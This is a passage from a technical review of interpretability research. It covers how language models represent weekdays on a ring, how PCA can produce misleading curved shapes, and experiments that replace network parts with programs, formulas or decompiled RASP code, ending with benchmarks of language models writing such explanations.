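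Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a simulated car in a valley. The car's position varies continuously, so the network's inputs regularly include intermediate positions, whereas for weekdays someone has to show that intermediate inputs exist. Steering along the fitted curve made the car climb smoothly in the predicted frames, while steering along a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

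### Seven steps around the ring

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether they do. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." For each day, they averaged the activations at the weekday's token, then fitted a closed spline through the seven averages, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. To steer a sentence, they subtracted its day's average from the activation and added a point on the spline, much as Gurnee and colleagues had done with character counts.

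With steering around the spline at a constant speed in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 changed the output much more smoothly.

They also measured how far a tiny change at layer 2 shifts the activation at layer 28, for points at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. This sensitivity is low in seven regions, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards like spokes. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity where real activations lie and higher sensitivity elsewhere, so the pattern suggests that the model treats the days as seven separate states.

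The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, Llama is 3.71 times as sensitive between days as at them, but for changes in all directions together the ratio is only 1.12. In GPT-2 XL the ratios are 1.34 and 1.01, so the effect is weak along the ring and practically absent across all directions. Part of the effect comes from the model's tendency to output weekday names. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output, the effect shrank substantially, although seven peaks remained. They caution that nobody fully understands what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether those regions reliably mark where real activations lie.

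### Why the two studies disagree

The studies use different prompts and steer different tokens at different layers. To separate the effects of these differences, Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions from the manifold-steering study. Steering the word "Monday" at layer 2 again gave steps, and steering the final token at layer 28 again gave a smooth change. The wording of the prompts therefore does not cause the disagreement.

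Layer 28 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, where changes in the activation affect the output fairly directly. A smooth path there will produce smooth probabilities even if its intermediate points represent nothing. After a change at layer 2, many later layers can still suppress small differences near a day and amplify those in the gaps between days.

The weekday's token carries the day in the question, while the final token, late in the network, carries the answer. Steering at the weekday's token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the final token never worked before layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

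So both results could be correct, each about a different ring. At the final token, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday might represent uncertainty about the answer, since Llama gives some probability to neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues don't rule this out, because they tested uncertainty only in statements that end in a full stop.

### Looking for something in the gaps

If the ring represented time continuously, each day would span about 51°, and times near midnight would lie almost 26° from noon. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. Changing the hour shifted the position on the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. The shifts were in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.

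Llama represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle. The main axis for clock time is at 88° to that plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the averages for each hour lies outside it. A plot of the plane shows only the remaining 0.2%, so anyone who looked only at that plot could easily conclude that the model stores the time of day on the weekday circle.

An intervention led to the same conclusion. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the off-ring direction that separates late from early times changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other.

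One test of uncertainty used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As a sentence became less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring towards the other day. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. With evenly balanced sentences, some activations lay near one day's spoke and some near the other's, so their average would lie in the gap, where there are few activations. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly.

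In the last test, differences in the text before each weekday made seven separate clusters look more like a continuous ring. The test used 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were spread widely across the plane. Their typical distance from the day's average was 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. To find the source of this spread, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text moved all seven points together, mostly without rotating them. After the researchers subtracted the average of the seven versions from each, the points formed seven clear clusters, and the spread fell to 0.23.

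I find this the most persuasive of their tests, because it uses ordinary text and explains why a raw plot would mislead. But it depends on what they chose to subtract. Raw activations do lie in the gaps, and the claim is that this is due to the context, not because they represent a time between two days.

### An equation through seven points

The same problem affects equations. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and compare two formulas for a position on the ring:

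(cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7)) and (cos(16πt/7), sin(16πt/7)).

The two formulas give the same position for every whole number t, because the second makes exactly one extra turn between consecutive days. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, at t = 0.5, the first gives an angle of about 26° and the second an angle of about 206°, on the opposite side of the ring. Measurements at the seven days can't distinguish the formulas, which are also equally long. The slower curve is the more sensible guess, but choosing it requires an assumption about what happens between the days.

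A spline passes through all seven weekday averages by construction, so its fit is not evidence that the spline is correct, and there are no other weekdays to test it on.

Theory doesn't settle the question either, because the derivation of the circle by Karkada and colleagues needs only seven evenly spaced words. On current evidence, an equation for Llama's weekdays should allow only whole-number values of t, which makes it little more than a table of seven positions. Gupta and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to other quantities. They point out that weekdays are discrete and suggest colour as a better test of continuity.

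### Arches and waves without a cycle

The days of the week form a cycle. Engels and colleagues also found twentieth-century years arranged around a circle in GPT-2, although those years do not form a cycle. PCA often produces curved shapes like this from data that are ordered but not cyclic.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration of this effect, which he called phantom oscillations. If signals vary smoothly over time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, PCA produces wave-like components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording warn that plotting these components against each other often gives shapes that look meaningful.

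The case of shifted copies is easy to work out. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* imagines many neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Neuron i's response is then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component shaped like its slope z′, which rises above zero and then dips below it. Larger shifts add further components with more ups and downs. The ten tuning curves for character counts are also roughly shifted copies of one hill, so we should expect some ringing in their projection.

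Even pure chance produces these shapes. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analyses a point that takes n random steps in a space with very many dimensions. Its position on the k-th component after t steps is proportional to

cos(πkt/n).

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the first two components trace a parabola, which looks like an arch. The second and third trace a curve that crosses itself, so in a walk of 1,000 steps, steps 167 and 833 fall on almost the same point. The paper's simulation of such a walk in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

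A small example shows where the arch comes from. Five items in a row are each represented by a vector of length 1, and the similarity of two items halves with every step between them. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.5, and the two ends have a similarity of 0.0625. PCA gives the following coordinates.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −0.62 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
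| Second component | 0.43 | −0.15 | −0.56 | −0.15 | 0.43 |

Plotting these against each other gives a horseshoe. The first component gives the order of the items, and the second measures only how far each item is from the middle. The bend is real. Neighbours are 1 apart, so items 1 and 3 would be 2 apart on a straight line, but they are 1.22 apart. However, the bend does not imply a cycle or a second quantity such as "extremeness".

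In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) found the same shape in voting data. They compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often each pair voted differently in 669 votes in 2005. Because only small differences seemed reliable, they used a measure, 1 − e^(−d), that flattens out as the difference d grows. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. They proved that a simple left-right ordering within a party is enough to produce a horseshoe with this measure, whereas the same method would have produced a straight line from exact distances.

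If the five items formed a ring, with item 5 next to item 1, the first two components would each hold 36% of the variance, rather than the 44% and 26% they hold in the row. The items would form a regular pentagon. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts pairs of components with equal variance for any evenly spaced ring.

Llama's weekday representations fit a ring much better than a row. In the clock-time sentences, the two components of the weekday plane account for 13.5% and 11.5% of the variance, and no gap between neighbouring days is wider than 60°. The cyclic order is therefore not an artifact, and only the space between the days remains in doubt.

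### Checks for a projection

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) shows some ways to check a suspicious shape. The researchers trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the vectors for proton and neutron numbers lay along a helix. Phantom oscillations typically appear at several frequencies, one per component, with the slowest explaining the most variance. That pattern would not explain some features of the helix, such as a split between odd and even numbers. When the researchers set all but the first few components to zero, the network kept most of its accuracy. When they stretched a fitted helix along its axis, the predicted binding energies shifted by a constant amount.

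Together with the weekday studies, this suggests a list of checks for anyone who presents a projection as an explanation:

- Report the rule for choosing the axes and how much of the variance they hold, and look outside the plotted plane for the quantity in question.
- Plot individual activations as well as averages, because an average can fall where there is no data.
- Measure distances in the full space. If the shape is a ring, its two "ends" should be as close as any other neighbours, and its main components should come in roughly equal pairs.
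- Run the same analysis on data that vary smoothly but have no cycle, such as a random walk.
- Include inputs that change something irrelevant, as "very rainy" does, and compare the size of the shifts.
- Find natural inputs that fall between the measured points before drawing a line through them.
- Move the activation along the shape at an early layer as well as a late one, and compare the effect with that of an equally large move in another direction.

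## Experiments that replace network parts with programs or formulas

Moving an activation along a curve tests one value at a time, and the network still does all the computing. When a program or formula replaces part of the network, any of its mistakes reach the later layers, including mistakes nobody thought to look for.

However, the damage from a replacement means little without a comparison, since some parts barely affect the output. Experiments on language models usually measure damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing among at each step (lower is better). Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10.0, and replacing one layer with a formula raises it to 10.4. This looks like a success until someone deletes the layer and finds that the perplexity rises only to 10.5. A fairer measure is the share of the damage avoided,

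1 − (P_formula − P_original) / (P_deleted − P_original),

which is 20% here. It is 100% for a perfect replacement and 0 for one that does no better than deletion. Even deletion is a rather weak opponent, since putting in the layer's average output, which takes no account of the text, often does less damage.

### Curve detectors and small recurrent networks

In an early replacement experiment from 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The network uses a family of neurons that each respond most strongly to curves of a different orientation. The researchers then wrote the weights for a set of artificial curve detectors by hand, and these responded to curves much as the learned ones do. This was a convincing test of their understanding, but it required studying many neurons closely.

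Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for much smaller networks. They trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state, on 62 tasks involving bits or whole numbers. For each task, they looked for the smallest network with perfect accuracy. The networks' hidden states often formed tight clusters. For example, when one network added binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, which represented two bits, the output digit and the carry.

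The method assigns bits or whole numbers to the clusters, makes a table of how the network moves between them, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. It then inserts the formulas into a Python loop. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the program was right every time. The method solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from example inputs and outputs.

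The method assumes that hidden states are discrete. It failed on networks trained to find the most common number in a list, because they used continuous variables. One-line labels are least adequate for this kind of representation.

### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write the programs and applied them to much larger networks. They studied all 1,664 attention heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read from. The weights for a sentence of n tokens form an n × n table called an attention map. In this study, an explanation of a head is a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a predicted map.

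They first recorded each head's attention maps on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Whole maps would not fit into a prompt, so they kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them as pairs of tokens. For example, the list for one head in GPT-2's first layer shows "everywhere" attending to itself with a weight of 1.000. The explainer model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, received about 4,000 tokens of such examples and instructions. Its programs could use standard libraries for arithmetic and grammar, for example to look up which word is a verb.

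The researchers scored each candidate by its overlap with the real map. If A is the real map and P the predicted one,

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ),

where the sums run over all pairs of tokens. Suppose a token really puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token, 0.2 on the previous token and 0.1 on itself, and the program puts everything on the first token. The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%.

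The explainer then revised each program once. For each revision, the researchers gave it sentences on which the program had done best and worst, with the real and predicted weights side by side. They kept whichever version did better on held-out sentences. In all, the explainer wrote fewer than 4,000 programs at a cost of about $150, or nine cents per head.

The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. An appendix to the paper gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. BERT was harder to fit, perhaps because its heads read in both directions. These scores are lower than the share of weight that matches. Since the weights for each token add up to 1 in both maps, an overlap of 69% means that about 82% of the weight matches, and 79% means about 88%.

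### Whose program is it?

These averages use the best-fitting program for each head, which Hayes, Li and Andreas found by trying every program on every head. The best fit was the program written for that head in only about six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. By the appendix's figures, the program written for a head had an average overlap of 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama.

Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. But it also shows that the explainer was poor at writing a program for a particular head. The program it wrote from a head's data nearly always did worse on that head than one it had written for another head, possibly because the strongest 2.5% of the weights reveal little about how a head spreads the rest. The explainer was more useful as a source of plausible patterns, from which an ordinary search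 could pick the right one. Any comments in the code about the head it was written for are therefore best ignored.

### Putting the programs into the models

To test the programs, Hayes and colleagues replaced the model's attention maps with the programs' predictions while the model was running, beginning with the heads the programs predicted best. They left the rest of each head in place, including the learned weights that determine what information it copies, so the programs explain only where a head reads from.

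Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama. Using programs of the wrong type instead, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token, raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. So the models are very sensitive to which tokens their heads attend to, and a program has to be roughly right to avoid a large rise in perplexity.

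In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing attention heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads replaced were mostly attention sinks, which direct nearly all their attention weight to the first token and add little to the output.

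Attention sinks also make it easy for a program to get a high overlap. If a head puts 85% of its weight on the first token and 15% on the subject of the sentence, a program that always attends to the first token has an overlap of 74%, equal to TinyLlama's average. But the program misses the head's attention to the subject, which is the part worth explaining. Replacing heads in order of overlap, highest first, therefore tends to start with the heads that matter least.

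A second test, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, has the same problem, because the questions don't depend much on the heads that were replaced. Replacing 30 to 40% of the models' heads with programs caused no significant drop in accuracy, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture the function of those heads almost completely. But deleting the heads preserved accuracy about as well until roughly half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence, because there the programs worked better than deletion.

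### What a program for a quantity would have to return

An attention pattern is a table of weights between pairs of tokens, whereas a representation manifold is a set of activations. A program for an attention head may well use a continuous quantity. For one of the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it could subtract the character count from the line width and put more weight on the last line break as the line fills up. But it would still output a table of weights, and its code would not include the rippled curve on which Haiku represents the count.

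To describe that curve, a program would have to take the text and return a point in activation space. For the character count, it could be very short:

```python
def line_position(text):
    count = len(text) - text.rfind("\n") - 1
    return curve(count)
```

Here `curve` is either a table of average activations or a parametric equation, and the line above it computes the number of characters since the last line break. The two parts can fail separately. The code counts exactly, but Haiku's estimate is rough, and a string such as "@@" can disrupt it. The curve might be wrong even where the count is right.

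A replacement test would remove the six dimensions that represent the count from the activation at every token in new text and insert the program's output. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this when they changed the represented count in one passage by swapping average activations. A full test would also need comparison replacements with known flaws, such as the average activation across all counts, the program's table in shuffled order, and a straight line. If the straight line worked as well as the curve, the model's output would not depend on the curve's shape, however well the curve fit the activations.

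### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression searches directly for a formula that matches a network part's inputs and outputs, instead of asking a language model for code. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) released software that does this for any part of a network built in PyTorch, a common programming framework, and then replaces that part with the formula.

The search treats each formula as a tree. In x·y + 2, the plus sign is at the top, with 2 on one branch and the product of x and y on the other. The number of nodes, five in this case, measures the formula's complexity. The program starts with several separate populations of random formulas. It repeatedly picks a few formulas, favours those with a small error and a small tree, and changes a copy by altering, adding or removing a node, or by swapping branches with another formula. It occasionally simplifies the formulas,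 tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations.

The result is a list with the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity. Tan and colleagues show such a list for a network that predicts how particles move when they repel each other with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The network computes a "message" for each pair of particles, adds up the messages each particle receives and converts the total into an acceleration. The table shows part of the list for one number in the message, leaving out scaling factors and added constants from the formulas.

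| Complexity | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.0888 |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 |
| 20 | as above, with a constant added to m₂ | 0.0125 |

Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles in each direction, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force. To choose a formula, the software computes a score for each row,

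score = −log(error / previous error) / (increase in complexity),

and takes the highest. Going from 16 to 18 nodes scores 0.35, while going from 18 to 20 scores only 0.01, so it chooses the formula with 18. This is the right law. Dividing Δx by r gives the direction of the force, which leaves 1/r² for its strength. The mixture of Δx and Δy does no harm, because the next part of the network can separate them again.

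The formula lacks m₁, the mass of the particle that feels the force. Tan and colleagues point out that the messages may represent accelerations instead of forces, in which case m₁ cancels out. Both versions lead to the same predictions.

The search worked better on networks with smaller messages. In the standard networks, each message had 100 numbers, and the search found the right form for four of the eight message components it examined (two for each of four force laws). When the researchers cut the messages down to two numbers during training, it found the right form for all eight, apart from small deviations. The two kinds of network predicted the motion about equally well. The researchers also gave the search helpful variables such as r, so it didn't have to build them from raw coordinates.

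In another experiment, formulas derived from a network were more accurate than the network on trajectories with new starting points. The network had learned the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, from a single trajectory. On later data from that trajectory, the network's error was about half that of the formulas, but on 200 trajectories with new starting points, the formulas were much more accurate. Tan and colleagues think the network had overfitted and relied on piecemeal rules. This is a good result for a physicist, but it makes the formulas a worse explanation of the network, because they don't describe what the network does where they are right and it is wrong.

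### Formulas in place of language-model layers

Tan and colleagues also replaced MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They wanted to make the model faster, but the experiment also tests how much of an MLP a formula can capture. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression, so they used PCA to reduce the inputs to 32 components and the outputs to 8. They then searched for a formula for each of the 8 output components.

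The performance loss could come from the formulas or from the reduction to so few dimensions. To separate the two, they ran the real MLPs with their inputs and outputs compressed in the same way. They also deleted the MLPs for comparison. The table gives the increase in perplexity on new text from a starting value of 10.79, with the least important MLPs replaced first.

| MLPs replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Deletion |
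|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

When one MLP is replaced, the formulas reduce performance no more than compression alone does, so the reduction in dimensions accounts for nearly all of the drop. When seven or more are replaced, the formulas perform better than the real MLPs do on compressed inputs. This may be because the search fitted the formulas to compressed inputs, while the MLPs had never trained on them.

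The MLP in the model's second layer was a clear exception. Compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, but the formulas raised it by 1,982. Tan and colleagues measured each layer separately before choosing which to replace, so they left this one out of the main comparison.

Replacing MLPs with formulas always does less damage than deleting them, but the advantage is smaller than the formulas' low damage suggests. The formulas avoid 21% of the damage from deletion when they replace one MLP, 33% when they replace four and 52% when they replace ten. Some of this improvement may not come from the formulas, because reversing a PCA compression normally adds the average output back in, which deletion does not do. Comparing the formulas with the average output alone would show how much they contribute, and comparing them with a linear map would show whether they need to be more than weighted sums.

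### Whether the formulas are readable

A short formula is readable only if its variables mean something. The force law is easy to read because its variables are masses and distances. A formula for one of Qwen's MLPs has up to 32 variables, each a principal component that nobody has named, so a person could follow the algebra and still not know what the MLP does.

Familiar variables are not enough either. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gives to arithmetic questions. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the software chose

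x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀).

The first term is correct multiplication. The second is meant to describe the model's errors, but the sine of a three-digit whole number is practically arbitrary. The formula puts the answer about 165 too low for 484 × 726 but only about 26 too low for 485 × 726, a difference that no reader could guess from the formula or explain. The plain product x₀x₁ was also on the list, but the scoring rule did not select it. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic biases in the model. A few large mistakes in the sample could also have produced them, and a test on new problems would help decide between these explanations.

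A formula can also be too simple to describe a network accurately. SymTorch can fit a formula to a network's behaviour near a single input, which is easier than describing the whole network. It produced five such formulas, each near a different input, for a network that predicts house prices in California. The shortest, −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅, had an R² of −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average. Only the longest fit well, with an R² of 0.81.

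### Decompiling a transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from the network's weights instead of its behaviour. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In the paper's version, `select` scores pairs of positions, `aggregate` uses the scores to take a weighted average, as an attention head does, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token. Another operation corresponds to an MLP. Most variables have one dimension for each possible token or each position, so their entries have an obvious meaning.

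They prove that a transformer of the GPT-2 type can be rewritten exactly as such a program, provided that linear maps can replace its normalisation steps, which rescale the activations. The program has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the attention heads, so it grows quickly as layers are added. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers.

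The second stage removes lines by learning which connections the method can replace with constants while keeping the network's output nearly the same. The method works on groups of lines first to avoid writing out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices with standard ones, such as a rule that matches identical tokens. Huang and colleagues consider the program successful if it gives the same answer as the network, at every position that counts, for at least 90% of inputs.

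Both of those networks had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and both shrank to three lines. In simplified form, they are

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The empty `s` means every position gets equal weight, so `a1` contains each character's share of the string. For "babc", leaving out special tokens, the shares are 0.25 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c. The second line uses these shares as scores, and the third converts the scores to probabilities, so the answer is b. The shares can take any value between 0 and 1. Unlike the method of Michaud and colleagues, this method does not need to turn the network's variables into bits or whole numbers.

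Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network worked on the longer inputs, and the method could decompile such a network for each of the eight. The method failed on the other three tasks, which were binary addition, checking whether a string has an even number of 1s, and copying strings with repeated symbols. On a second set of tasks, which used simple formal languages, 14 of 17 networks worked on longer inputs, and the method could decompile nine of those.

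Failing to decompile a network doesn't prove that it has no short program. The researchers could not decompile five language networks that were perfect at every length, because the networks' normalisation steps could not be made linear. They argue that a failure is informative, since a network that breaks down on longer inputs probably has no simple algorithm to find. This is plausible for addition, where the network got only half the answers right even at the lengths it had trained on.

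A short program may also contain a lot of numbers. In the program for sorting, one `select` uses a matrix with a row and a column for each of about 150 possible numbers, so it has over 20,000 entries. The researchers had to read it as a heat map, which shows that each number attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself. In the published programs, standard operations replaced only 34% of the `select` matrices, 30% of the `project` matrices and 19% of the MLPs. People have to interpret the rest by looking at plots or sample inputs.

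All these networks had at most four layers and learned a single task. Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training text is so varied, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string with no repeated tokens finds where the current token occurred before and outputs the token that followed it. Attention heads in large language models are known to do the same.

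### Different programs for the same behaviour

A program may pass every replacement test without being the only one that would. Michaud and colleagues give two programs, both extracted from networks that add up the last five numbers in a list. One keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. The other starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them with lines such as

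next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480.

Both give the right answers. The second is hard to understand because it describes the hidden state in awkward coordinates, which the method can usually simplify. Changing the coordinates changes the formula but not what the network does.

One network can have two programs with different structures that both meet the 90% standard. Huang and colleagues repeated their pruning on each of 21 networks, using a different penalty on program length each time. For ten networks, every run that met the standard led to the same program. For another seven, these runs differed only in how much they had pruned. For each of the remaining four, at least one run kept some connections that the published program lacked and removed some that it had.

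When networks lead to different programs, the networks themselves may really differ. For most of the algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent character gave the same program, although the connections left after pruning differed. Of the ten trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, seven could be decompiled, and these gave four distinct programs. The researchers also found two quite different methods for this copying task. One records triples of neighbouring symbols in a single large variable, while the other uses only attention.

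Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that a network's behaviour alone may not reveal which algorithm it uses. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it in RASP, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, then built each one into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so a sorting program could replace an entire counting network with hardly any change in the answers.

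Sun and Toneva tell the algorithms apart by comparing activations. They make a variant of one network by changing parts that don't affect its answers, then measure how well a linear map can turn the variant's activations into the original's and into those of a second network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be equally close to both. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the activations do not distinguish the networks, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 with the counting ones, while networks with the same algorithm scored much higher than either.

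This comparison doesn't require anyone to write down the algorithm, so a high score shows that two networks work alike but not how they work. The comparison could still help choose between rival programs proposed to explain a trained network. Someone could build each program into a transformer, as Sun and Toneva did with their six programs, and check which transformer's activations match the trained network's.

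## Tests of language models as authors of equations and code

A language model wrote the programs for attention heads, but the program it wrote for a given head was rarely the best one for that head. The explainer model may have missed a simple rule, or the head may not follow one. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a trained network, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can separate them by building a function themselves and hiding its definition from the explainer. They can also use the known definition to check that the scoring method gives a correct explanation the maximum score and a vague one a lower score.

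### FIND, a baseline from 2023

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions of this kind. About a thousand take numbers, a thousand take strings of letters, and the rest imitate parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to one topic. Some numeric functions have added noise, and some behave differently inside a randomly chosen interval. The explainer could run a function on any inputs but could not see its code. It had to describe each function in words and, for those that take numbers or strings, also write a Python version.

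A Python version g of a numeric function f passed if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128, where E stands for the average. GPT-4 passed on 33% of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12% and the larger of two Llama 2 models on 1%.

If anything, this test is lenient. The denominator is the average square of f rather than its variance, so a program can pass easily when f has a large constant part. For f(x) = x + 300, a program that always returns 300 scores 0.057 and passes, although it misses all the variation in f. A program can also pass while ignoring a short interval where f behaves differently. For example, if f is |x| except on an interval 20 units wide, where it returns roughly 64, a program that returns |x| everywhere still passes.

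For string functions, GPT-4's code had to return exactly the right string, and it succeeded 23% of the time. GPT-4's descriptions of string functions in words scored 82% on a different test, in which a second language model read the description and picked which of three input-output pairs matched it. One pair came from the function described and two came from other functions. Both Llama 2 models scored 33% on this test, the same as guessing.

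Suppose the hidden function replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the word, so that "apple" becomes "flppa". An explainer that detects only the reversal writes "reverses the word" and code that does the same. The code returns "elppa" for "apple" and gets every other word wrong too. But a judge who uses the description to choose between "flppa", "APPLE" and "bpple" will pick "flppa", so the description passes.

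On a scale where guessing scores zero, 82% becomes about 73%, which is still three times the score for code. The leniency of the test may not account for the whole gap, because GPT-4 may sometimes have understood a function and then made a mistake in the code. But we can't conclude from such figures that language models explain better in prose than in programs. The lenient test is nearly useless for a quantity. For example, the label "time of day" would pick out a sentence about a train at 16:15 from two about cooking, however the network arranges the hours.

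FIND also showed that an explainer's success depends heavily on the inputs it tries. GPT-4 tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders. Giving GPT-4 ten starting words, two of them relevant, raised its score on topic functions from 56% to 89%.

### Choosing, proposing, fitting and testing

GPT-4 is long out of date, and later work has looked more closely at which parts of the job a language model should do. Writing an equation for a representation involves four steps that need different skills: choosing the variable (the hour), proposing a form (a circle), fitting the constants (the centre and the two axes) and testing the result. Gurnee and colleagues lost time on choosing the variable when they trained probes for the wrong quantities. Fitting the constants is routine for a computer but infeasible in prose,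 since the helix for one layer of GPT-J has tens of thousands of them.

*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, July 2026) compared several ways of dividing the work between GPT-5.1 and PySR, an evolutionary formula search like the one in SymTorch. As "search controller", GPT-5.1 set which variables and operations PySR could use and how complex its formulas could become. PySR then built the formulas and fitted the constants, and fixed numerical rules determined which formulas to keep. As "equation author", GPT-5.1 wrote the formulas, and a numerical solver fitted only the constants. As "candidate decider", GPT-5.1 also selected which of PySR's formulas to keep.

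They tested each arrangement on 74 equations from physics, giving the search at most 500 examples of each equation. They also ran PySR alone and two existing systems, LLM-SR and DrSR, in which a language model directs the whole search. The table shows how many predictions on new data were within 10% of the correct value, the squared error divided by the variance, and the average number of tokens per equation.

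| Arrangement | Within 10% | Normalised error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search controller | 95.8% | 0.034 | 91,000 |
| Candidate decider | 95.2% | 0.030 | 103,000 |
| PySR alone | 92.2% | 0.104 | none |
| Equation author | 89.2% | 0.387 | 450,000 |
| LLM-SR | 89.2% | 0.051 | 2,208,000 |
| DrSR | 66.5% | 0.169 | 2,835,000 |

GPT-5.1 did better when it guided the search for equations than when it wrote them itself, and guiding the search took a fifth of the tokens. The equations it wrote were less accurate than those PySR found without a language model.

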